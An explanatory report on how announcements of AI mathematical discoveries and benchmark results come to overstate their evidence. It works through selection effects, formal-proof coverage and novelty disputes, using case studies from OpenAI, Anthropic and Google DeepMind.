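# Inflated claims about AI discoveries and benchmark results: how they arise and how to check them

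## What a scientific claim asserts and what different checks can show

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mostly large language models trained to write text and code, now produce original results in mathematics and other sciences. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old statement about polynomials. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that experts called the result a milestone. On November 20 Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.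 On November 21 a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted the whole proof.

AI has solved major open problems, so we know it can make discoveries. It is still worth checking how far the wording of each announcement goes beyond the evidence.

In this report, a *claim* is what the writer of an announcement, paper or headline says a result shows. A *check* is any test of a claim, and *inflation* is the gap between a claim and what its checks support. An inflated claim need not be false. In October 2025, for example, people at OpenAI presented correct solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as newer than they were. Medical researchers use a related word, *spin*, for reporting that makes a result look stronger than the data support, and they have run experiments on how it affects readers.

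### The five parts of a claim

Someone who writes that an AI has made a scientific discovery usually asserts that the result is correct, new and important, that the AI itself produced it, and that it holds beyond the cases tested. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluators report correctness, novelty, significance, autonomy and generality separately, because a single score would hide the trade-offs between them. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, also treat novelty, importance and validity as separate judgments, and add that a finding can be new to the model but already in the literature.

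Any one of the five can fail while the others hold. In January 2013 the mathematicians Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a famous question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Their approach was new and the question mattered, but within days readers found a gap in the proof that they could not close, and Gallardo and Cowen withdrew the paper. They published a valuable idea from the work in 2016, without the theorem, according to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an account of the problem on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

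Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from a project that began on August 7, 2026, contains 29,511 theorems, and Anthropic lists two independent external checkers for it. Its correctness is about as secure as a proof's can be, but its novelty is easy to overstate. Only the formalisation is new, because Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor proved the theorem in the 1990s and Claude's version follows their argument.

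A result can also be correct and new but of no interest. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which presents a system for judging novelty automatically, gives the example of theorems that are not in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics, but that a standard automated routine can prove immediately without any real mathematical idea. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that generating a large number of hypotheses does not establish their scientific value.

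Two Google DeepMind systems earned 28 of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the equivalent of a silver medal. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that experts had first translated the problems into the systems' formal languages. The score is still valid, but it would be wrong to say that the systems earned it unaided.

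Cryptography offers the clearest example of how a valid result may not hold beyond the cases tested. In July 2026 Anthropic published an improved attack on "reduced-round" AES, which the cryptographer Matthew Green discussed in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026). AES is a standard cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full one has. An attack on one of these versions can be correct, new and entirely the model's work without breaking the full cipher that people use.

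### Benchmarks, baselines and records

Many AI results come as scores. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A *baseline* is the existing method, simple rule or human performance that they compare a new result with. The *state of the art* is the best result known so far on a task or problem. The *harness* is the software, tools, prompts and budget used to run the model in a test. An *open problem* is a question with no known solution, though on a published list "open" means only that the list's keeper knows of no solution.

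One result from August 2026 illustrates most of these terms. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and this figure was both the baseline and the state of the art. An unreleased version of Claude raised it to 67.2%. The harness was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting the model work on a computer. Anthropic reported that the run took two sessions and 31 million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) said plainly that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis itself and failed. The new record lasted a little over three months, until the November proof showed that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line.

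### What each check can settle

| Check | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement matches the original problem; novelty; importance |
| Verifying program | A particular object has the required property | Cases nobody ran; novelty; importance |
| Benchmark score | How a system did on these tasks with this harness | Other tasks; whether any output is a discovery |
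| Laboratory experiment | An effect appeared under these conditions | Other conditions; often the cause; novelty |
| Expert reading | Importance, and correctness with some risk of error | Errors the reader missed; work the reader does not know |
| Literature search | The result is old, if the search finds it | Whether it is new, if the search finds nothing; correctness |

A small program called the kernel checks a formal proof and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones. This is the strongest check on correctness there is, but its scope is narrow. According to Jiang and colleagues, acceptance establishes that the exact statement given follows from the declared logic, axioms and libraries. A translation into Lean can be provable even if it changes the meaning of the original problem, and it takes a mathematician to notice the change.

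Some results can be checked with much simpler tools. The Jacobian conjecture, as stated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026), is that a polynomial map F from n complex variables to n complex variables has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. A program can verify a counterexample by expanding the determinant, confirming that it is a nonzero constant, and checking that F sends two different points to the same place, which means F has no inverse. Anyone with computer algebra software can repeat the calculation. According to *Beyond Correctness*, the counterexample extends immediately to every dimension from three upward. It does not by itself settle the case of two variables. The calculation is decisive only because one exception refutes a general statement. Checking a million cases of a conjecture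 would not prove that it holds for the next one.

Problems with benchmark scores tend to arise after the measurement, in how the result is described. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes a system that obtains a valid benchmark result, which its developers then report in words that imply a broader scientific discovery. The score also depends on the prompt, tools and budget, so the same model may score differently if any of these change.

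Experiments can be affected by contamination, drifting instruments and variation between batches of reagents. Yang and colleagues note that when an experiment fails, the fault may lie in the theory, the material, the instrument or the analysis. Repeating a test helps to the extent that the repeat is independent. They observe that a replication can reuse the original protocol and that two AI reviewers can share the same underlying model, so they want reports to state what differed between tests instead of how many testers there were.

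Expert reading is the only one of the six checks that directly assesses a result's importance. It is slow and fallible, so it works best alongside other checks. For the 67.2% result, two Anthropic mathematicians validated the paper, the outside specialists Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston examined it at short notice, and Claude supplied a formal proof.

A literature search can disprove a claim that a theorem is new by finding an earlier paper that contains it. If the search finds nothing, the theorem may still appear in a paper the searchers missed. Finding nothing in a library of formalised mathematics is even weaker evidence of novelty, because most published mathematics has never been formalised.

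None of the six shows who or what produced a result. To establish that, outsiders need records of the work, such as prompts, logs, failed attempts and human edits. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, looked at recent results in information theory and found that "AI-discovered mathematics" could mean that a model suggested a proof, took part in a long mathematical dialogue, coordinated computations, or served as one component of a larger search program. They recommend that authors disclose the AI's part at each stage. A polished paper is poor evidence of how much the AI did, and *AutoResearch AI* (2026) warns that readers easily mistake polish for autonomy. Even at the highest level of autonomy that *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) defines, a human steers the work, verifies the results and confirms that they are original.

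When an announcement is mainly about what an AI can do, the claim depends on how much of the work the AI did. The AI's share seems not to matter when judging a theorem itself. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a report on AI-guided proofs, argues that mathematicians should judge a theorem on its merits however it came about, with the process disclosed. If AI help lowers the credit, researchers will have a reason to hide it.

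### A worked example: the invariant subspace problem

The wording of Anthropic's announcement of December 2, 2026 largely matches the checks. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for moving vectors that respect addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator has at least one direction that it only rescales. The line in that direction is called an *invariant subspace* because the operator keeps vectors on the line. The standard setting for the infinite-dimensional version is a separable Hilbert space such as ℓ², which consists of the infinite sequences of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. The question is whether every bounded operator T on such a space (one that stretches vectors by at most a fixed factor) has a closed invariant subspace other than {0} and the whole space.

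The problem is hard because the subspace must be closed, meaning that it contains its own limit points. Without this requirement, it is easy to show that the answer is yes. For any nonzero vector x, the finite linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form a subspace that T maps into itself and that is too small to fill the whole space.

Victor Lomonosov proved in 1973 that a large class of operators have invariant subspaces. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without any, but they did so in Banach spaces, a wider family than Hilbert spaces, so the question stayed open for Hilbert spaces.

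Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", that constructs an operator on ℓ² whose only closed invariant subspaces are {0} and ℓ² itself. The answer to the old question of whether every bounded operator on ℓ² has another closed invariant subspace is therefore no. The operator is a limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, and the proof assumes that another closed invariant subspace exists and derives a contradiction.

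A formal proof in Lean addresses whether the result is correct. It has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two outside checking programs accepted its main theorems. Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine compares the Lean statement with the one in the paper, and it lists the differences there. Matemáticas y sus fronteras mentions two, both concerning the construction: Lean reaches the operator through a weaker kind of limit, and one estimate has an extra factor of two.

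*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) addressed a reasonable doubt about whether the Lean theorem really is the Hilbert-space problem. Go Check Yourself (GCY), a website that re-runs published proofs, rebuilt the code from source and ran it through three checkers. Its auditors then expanded every definition in the statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces and closed subspaces. When they deleted the closedness condition, Lean rejected the proof, as it should. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has also published a walkthrough of the construction for human readers.

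The evidence for novelty comes from the literature. The counterexamples of the 1980s do not apply to Hilbert spaces. The best-known recent attempts, by Enflo (2023) in *On the invariant subspace problem in Hilbert spaces* and by Charles Neville the same year, claimed that every bounded operator has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace, which the checked proof contradicts. An overlooked earlier solution is possible, but it is much less likely for a problem that specialists have watched for decades than for an obscure one.

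The paper credits some of its method to an October result by OpenAI. That result addressed a more modest problem, about subspaces that are invariant under every operator commuting with T. An operator can lack such subspaces and still have ordinary invariant subspaces. Claude read OpenAI's construction on November 5, while working on the proof. It kept the idea of building the operator from blocks and found a different way to couple them.

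In 2009, 17 years before there was an AI result to promote, the online list Open Problem Garden rated the problem's importance "high" and called it one of the most famous in functional analysis.

The claim about the AI's role has the least support. According to a note at the end of the paper, an internal research version of Claude obtained the proof on November 14. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the writing. Antipov (2026) notes in the Russian news report *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the company did not identify the model. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun it, so this part of the claim depends on Anthropic's own account.

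The result holds for every separable infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, because all of them are isomorphic to ℓ². But it is only that some operator on such a space has no invariant subspaces, and Lomonosov's theorem still guarantees them for the operators it covers. It would therefore be wrong to write in a headline that operators in infinite dimensions have no invariant subspaces. The coverage cited here instead erred toward caution. Antipov wrote of a "possible solution", and the Spanish blog phrased its headline as a question.

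## Many attempts, few announcements: how selection inflates results

The invariant subspace announcement concerned a single problem and proof, but developers also publish lists of successes, and it matters how many attempts they made to get them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which appeared around August 1, 2026, presents new results on ten problems in fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. An internal version of the company's model Astra found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. The AI blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no information on how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving them.

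A month later, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated an unconfirmed rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions. If the rumour is true, the model solved about 2% of the problems. If it is true and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each solution really cost about 50 times what the successful runs alone suggest.

All ten results can still be correct, and the formal proofs are good evidence that they are. But the number of failures matters for any claim about how capable the model is. When the check is less reliable than a formal proof, the number of failures also affects how likely each published result is to be right.

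### How many accepted results are right

Suppose a developer runs a model on many problems, checks every answer and announces the ones that pass. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right, *s* the share of right answers that pass the check, and *f* the share of wrong answers that pass it. Out of *N* attempts, *pN* are right, and *psN* of those pass. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are wrong, and (1 − *p*)*fN* of those pass as well. Dividing the right answers that pass by all the answers that pass gives

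share of accepted results that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts produce a right answer, and a check passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. On average, it passes 45 right answers and 47.5 wrong ones, so only about 49% of the announced results are right. If the check passed only 0.1% of wrong answers, about one wrong answer would get through and about 98% of the announced results would be right.

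| Share of attempts that are right (*p*) | Wrong answers that pass (*f*) | Right results accepted, per 1,000 attempts | Wrong results accepted, per 1,000 attempts | Share of accepted results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 45 | 0.95 | 98% |
| 50% | 5% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 1 | 82% |

The table assumes that 90% of right answers pass. Raising that to 100% would barely help in the first row, where the share of passing answers that are right would go from 49% to 51%. When most attempts fail, that share depends mostly on how many wrong answers pass. The third row has the same check as the first but a much better source of answers. A reviewing process that works well for authors who are usually right can therefore let through many errors when applied to thousands of machine-written attempts at hard problems.

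Although *N*, the number of attempts, cancels out of the formula, readers need it to estimate *p*. If *A* of *N* attempts pass, then *A*/*N* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so *p* = (*A*/*N* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). If the share of attempts that pass is no larger than *f*, every result that passed could be an error. A reader who knows only that 90 results passed cannot rule this out.

### The best of many scores is too high

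Selection can also inflate benchmark scores. A score reflects a system's ability but also some luck, in the choice of questions and in the run itself, so the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one.

Suppose that 20 variants of a model are equally good and that their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed noise. If Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single score is less than *x* standard deviations above the mean, the chance that this is true of all 20 scores is Φ(*x*)²⁰. This equals one half when *x* is about 1.82, so the best score has an even chance of being at least that far above the mean. On average, the best score is about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean with 5 variants, 1.9 with 20, and 2.5 with 100.

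If a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a 200-question test has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. Among 20 variants, each with the same 60% chance, the highest score would average about 66.5%. This inflation is smaller if the variants tend to get the same questions right, because their scores differ less from one another. A developer can remove the bias by retesting the winner on fresh questions and reporting only the second score. The same bias arises when developers privately test several variants on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and publish only the best one.

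Choosing the best of several proofs is less of a problem. If a sound check confirms the chosen proof, it is correct regardless of earlier failures. But those failures matter for claims about reliability. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its runs has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 runs (1 − 0.9²⁰), and a reader who sees only the success may think the model is far more reliable than it is. For example, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports running an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level problems from specialists in several fields. Readers therefore know how many problems the model tried, but for some of them OpenAI showed the best of a few attempts.

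Retrying can also produce false results when the check is imperfect. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, and the check passes 5% of wrong answers. In 20 independent tries, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Readers therefore need to know the number of tries per problem as well as the number of problems.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI disclosed much more about its next large release. On October 6, 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised statistics on the number of attempted problems, an estimate of the computing power used and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers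 challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that number, which was missing in August. Readers can now calculate that the model produced a publishable result for about 9.3% of the problems.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the 372 as problems that OpenAI claims to have solved fully, and another 27% as problems where it claims special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, just under 6% of those it tried. This is still an extraordinary number of open problems for one release. The figure of 722 manuscripts sounds larger because there are nearly two per family.

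*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. If so, heavy retrying on each problem is not the main worry. OpenAI also said that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its subscription service for demanding work. That average leaves out failed attempts. If they took as long, the total would be about 32 hours for each family of results.

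At least one result was an exception. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, the function in the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's account, this proof did not come from the standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more than three hours. The result has a formal proof, and the November proof of the full hypothesis has since confirmed and superseded it for the zeta function. The manuscript also covers a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions, which the Riemann hypothesis does not settle.

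Accounts differ on how many of the manuscripts have formal proofs. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, put the share at around 45% on November 12, but counted every paper that came with "some Lean code". This looser condition probably explains most of the gap. The share may also have grown between the two dates, because OpenAI had promised to add formalisations as it obtained them.

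Some of the Lean code covers less than the paper it accompanies. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the Xena blogger counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, with no restriction on dimension or characteristic. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The blogger calls that corollary an impressive achievement and stresses that OpenAI never claimed the code proved more. The blogger has the impression that OpenAI published before some formalisations were complete. The result gets inflated when a reader sees "Lean" beside a paper's title and assumes that a computer has checked the theorem in the title.

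Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original ones. In November, Xena wrote that the necessary tests had still not been done systematically for this collection. The blogger added that Lean itself has had a bug that made it unsound, and concluded that AI-written Lean code is an important signal once someone has run those tests.

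More than half the papers lacked Lean code, which is unsurprising because formalising a proof can take far more work than writing it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives the example of an earlier OpenAI result on the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem about points in the plane. The written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised.

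The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent manuscripts used, so OpenAI withdrew all three. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Some changes repaired proofs or corrected statements, but others clarified assumptions or updated a citation, so it would be unfair to count all 14 as mathematical failures.

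Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that includes only errors somebody has found, so it is not the release's error rate. Xena still counted three withdrawals five weeks later. That is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on how many of the papers specialists had read closely by then.

Errors in a collection like this can also spread, because some papers build on others. The proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed. If three papers each had an independent 95% chance of being right, a conclusion that needed all three would have about an 86% chance.

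OpenAI warned in the repository's README, its introductory file, that some of the unformalised findings may be wrong and that the level of verification varies from result to result, according to Chen (2026), *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. In the announcement, which more people are likely to read, OpenAI calls the contents "new mathematical results" and gives no such warning. After the withdrawals, a spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomes scrutiny, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair. They described this as an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts, according to 金融界.

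A 9.3% pass rate is almost exactly the rate in the invented example in which only half the accepted results were right. But if only 0.1% of wrong answers pass and 90% of right ones do, the formula gives the same pass rate when about 99% of the accepted results are right. Readers cannot tell from the number of attempts alone which case is closer, because the announcement gives no error rate for the checks OpenAI made before publishing. This doubt mainly concerns the results without Lean code. About a fifth of the 372 results are counterexamples, which are often quicker to verify than general proofs.

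Outsiders cannot repeat the attempts because OpenAI has not released the model, so the company is the only source for the figure of 4,000. Leech and colleagues also note that 9.3% is well below the 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The rates are comparable only if the two sets of problems were equally hard, and a developer can raise any success rate by choosing easier problems.

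Like OpenAI, *Bolzano* (2026) discloses its attempts. The paper presents a system that extracts open questions from research papers and searches for proofs. It reports 3,800 attempts across four automated experiments and describes how its authors screened and reviewed the output.

### Google DeepMind's 700 Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, a January 2026 Google DeepMind study by Feng, Trinh and colleagues, gives the numbers at each stage of checking an AI's answers to open mathematics problems. The problems came from Thomas Bloom's website, launched in 2023, which collects problems that Erdős posed. From December 2 to 9, 2025, the researchers ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini model, on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open.

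Aletheia includes a verifier, an AI component that reads proofs in ordinary mathematical language and judges whether they hold. It marked 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, then narrowed the candidates quickly to 27, accepting that some of their judgments might be unreliable. Specialists examined those 27 and consulted outside experts when they were sure of a proof but not of its novelty. These are the final counts, as revised on February 5:

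| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers the AI verifier marked as potentially correct | 212 |
| Ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |
| Definitely graded right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Technically correct, but missing the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct in the intended sense | 13 |
| Correct as intended, but already in the literature | 9 |
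| Correct as intended and apparently new | 4 |

If the team had announced everything its AI verifier passed, more than two-thirds of the gradable answers would have been wrong, and only about one in 15 would have answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The verifier passed 137 gradable answers that were wrong. Even if all 488 answers it did not pass were also wrong, those 137 would be 22% of the 625 wrong answers, so *f*, the share of wrong answers that passed, is at least 22%. The counts do not determine *s*, the share of right answers that passed, because the team lacked the time to grade the 488.

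The 50 answers that missed the point were valid proofs of something other than the intended problem. Some listed problems were too easy because they contained transcription errors or Erdős's own mistakes. More often, Aletheia chose the wrong meaning of an ambiguous term because the researchers had not given it the conventions explained on Bloom's site. Formalising the proofs would not have revealed this. In the Lean community's chat archive (2026), Joseph Myers observed that having an AI formalise its own work could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 technically correct ones, but would do much less to show whether what it had proved was interesting.

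Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051. Four considered it correct, but the fifth did not, because the model had justified an important step by citing "standard comparison theorems" without further detail. They could not settle the disagreement, so the paper uses the answer from another run, and the team said it would publish both answers. This is a small case of choosing among attempts, and readers can judge it for themselves because Feng and colleagues disclose it.

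Only four of Aletheia's 13 results were new answers, or 0.6% of the 700 problems it tried. In five of the other cases it found that someone had already published a solution, and in four it worked out an answer but people later found an earlier one. Two of the new answers settle only part of a problem with several parts, and the researchers did not think any of the new ones substantial enough for a research paper of its own. These figures describe a system from December 2025, and models have become much stronger since.

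The researchers emphasised the failures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They argue that people who say AI is accelerating science often present only the cases where it saved time, and leave out the hours experts spend checking wrong answers and searching for earlier solutions. They are still optimistic that the balance will improve.

The number of new solutions kept changing during the study, and at one point was nine. Jiang and colleagues report five new solutions and eight already published ones, which appears to be the count before the February revision. The number of new solutions then fell to four. Feng and colleagues attribute every reduction to questions about the existing literature, not to mathematical errors.

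## Correct results presented as newer than they are

Mistakes about novelty, like those that reduced Feng and colleagues' count, are hard to avoid because calling a result new means claiming that no earlier paper contains it, and nobody has read every paper.

Lists of open problems make such mistakes more likely, because readers take "open" to mean that no solution exists, when it may only mean that the list's keeper doesn't know of one. A mathematician may have published an answer to one of the hundreds of smaller questions Erdős posed without knowing that Erdős had asked it. A literature search can miss a paper that uses different terms, and mathematicians in different fields often have different names for the same thing.

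A language model can reproduce an argument from the published mathematics it was trained on without citing the source. The people preparing the paper then have to recognise the argument themselves, which is hard outside their own specialties. A formal proof in a system such as Lean shows that the argument is correct, but not that it is new.

### The Erdős posts of October 2025

On October 12, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote on X that the company's model GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". His example was Erdős problem 339, which he said the model had "solved" (his quotation marks) by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), the mathematician Mark Sellke then said that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and had made "significant partial progress"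 on another eleven. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved" problems and made progress on eleven others, and that all of them had been open for decades.

Sellke's post accurately described the problems as "listed as open" on a website. Weil's post gave the same numbers but made a false claim about the problems themselves, calling them "previously unsolved."

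Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and he personally had not known about them. The AI news site The Decoder quotes him as saying "misinterpretation", a milder word. Weil's post is now gone, and The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

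The Decoder also faulted Bubeck, who knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still used the phrase "found solutions". The phrase can refer to locating an existing proof, but most people reading about unsolved problems will assume it means inventing a new one.

GPT-5's actual contribution, finding papers that the keeper of the collection had missed, was useful. Ordinary searches often fail in this literature because it is scattered and its terminology is inconsistent. Terence Tao saw such searches as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. According to The Decoder, he knew of "isolated examples of progress" on difficult questions but thought AI most valuable for saving time on tedious work.

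### From finding papers to finding proofs

That description of AI was reasonable in autumn 2025 but soon went out of date. By the end of January 2026, Google DeepMind had reported a handful of apparently new answers to minor Erdős problems. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946.

The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row at unit spacing give *n* − 1 such pairs, and carefully chosen grids give somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so the maximum would grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model showed that some arrangements beat this limit. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as a straightforward query to a chatbot. It also calls the result the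 first AI proof that the top journal in mathematics would probably have published if people had produced it without AI.

There is good evidence that this disproof of the unit distance conjecture was new. Specialists had worked on the problem for 80 years, so an earlier disproof would have been hard to overlook. OpenAI also lists five papers in which other researchers drew consequences from the result in the following weeks, including one showing that the sum-product conjecture, another well-known statement, is false for real numbers. If a disproof had already been in print, somebody would probably have drawn these consequences sooner.

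### The ten Astra results

The mathematicians who objected to OpenAI's announcement of ten results around August 1, 2026 complained about ideas inside the proofs and about how OpenAI had described the state of each field. They did not say that anyone had proved the theorems before.

In its original announcement, OpenAI wrote that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result" for at least ten years, and usually far longer. It later changed this wording, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

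One of the ten results is an upper limit on how tightly equal-sized balls can fill a space of 1,000 dimensions or more. OpenAI's limit is lower than any known before, and nobody disputed that. But the proof depends on an argument that the paper presented as original but that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016. Miller accused OpenAI of deliberately disregarding earlier work and said the pattern "points to research misconduct". The missing credit is a fault, but it does not show intent, because it would also be missing if the model had reproduced the argument and nobody at OpenAI had recognised it.

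Understanding why the non-sofic group is a different case takes some mathematics. A group is a collection of operations, such as the symmetries of an object, that can be combined and undone. Its multiplication table lists the result of combining each pair. A group is *sofic* if permutations of a finite set can imitate any finite piece of this table as accurately as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, Benjamin Weiss asked whether every countable group is sofic, and for more than 25 years nobody knew of an exception.

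The Rényi Institute (2026), the Hungarian mathematics institute where Gábor Kun works, has described the earlier research that Astra's proof used. Kun had studied finite networks that approximate a group with "property (T)", a strong form of rigidity. He proved that, after a negligible change, such a network splits into expanders, which are pieces so well connected that no large part is joined to the rest by only a few links. Kun and Andreas Thom then proved that if a good approximation exists on a single expander, any group whose operations commute with those of the rigid group must be easy to approximate by finite structures.

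The two theorems cannot be combined directly, because Kun's theorem produces many expanders and the joint theorem needs a single one. Astra's argument uses a new method to match the separate pieces and extract one approximation from them. It then uses a copy of Thompson's group V, an infinite group that lacks the required finite approximations. This gives a contradiction, so the group containing both parts cannot be sofic.

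Kun's paper dates from 2016 and the joint paper from 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the two papers show people had not reached a stalemate. He blamed a "big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible", not the OpenAI mathematicians who wrote the new paper, who he thought did their best to attribute the ideas. Scientific American itself wrote that the OpenAI paper failed to cite these ideas properly. That is hard to reconcile with the Rényi Institute's account that the manuscript explicitly names both theorems as its principal inputs. For the non-sofic group, then, the exaggeration was mostly in the announcement.

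Most readers would conclude from OpenAI's words "no progress" that the field was stuck, but it had recently produced both theorems the proof depends on. OpenAI could point to the words "on the main result" and argue that the phrase is true in the narrowest sense, since nobody had exhibited a non-sofic group before August.

The phrase also didn't fit well with a third result, on quantum parallel repetition. In this problem, two players who share quantum particles but cannot communicate answer a referee's questions in many rounds played at once. The goal is to determine how fast their chance of winning every round falls as the number of rounds grows. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that it falls at a polynomial rate, and OpenAI's theorem shows that it falls exponentially. The blogger thezvi quotes Yuen's reaction at length in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.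 Yuen was gratified that the proof starts where his paper left off. He thought it got further by using techniques that operator theorists probably already know "in some collective fashion".

The write-up disappointed Yuen because it spends many words on routine setup and then introduces the crucial step deep in the paper as if it were obvious. Readers who can't tell which step was difficult will also struggle to tell which one is new.

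An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and is meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. The company planned to make small updates to the paper that week. OpenAI's announcement discussed attribution only as a choice between human and AI authorship, arguing that people should not sign a proof that an AI system generated. That position is sensible, but it doesn't address Miller's complaint, because he wanted credit for an argument in his own paper.

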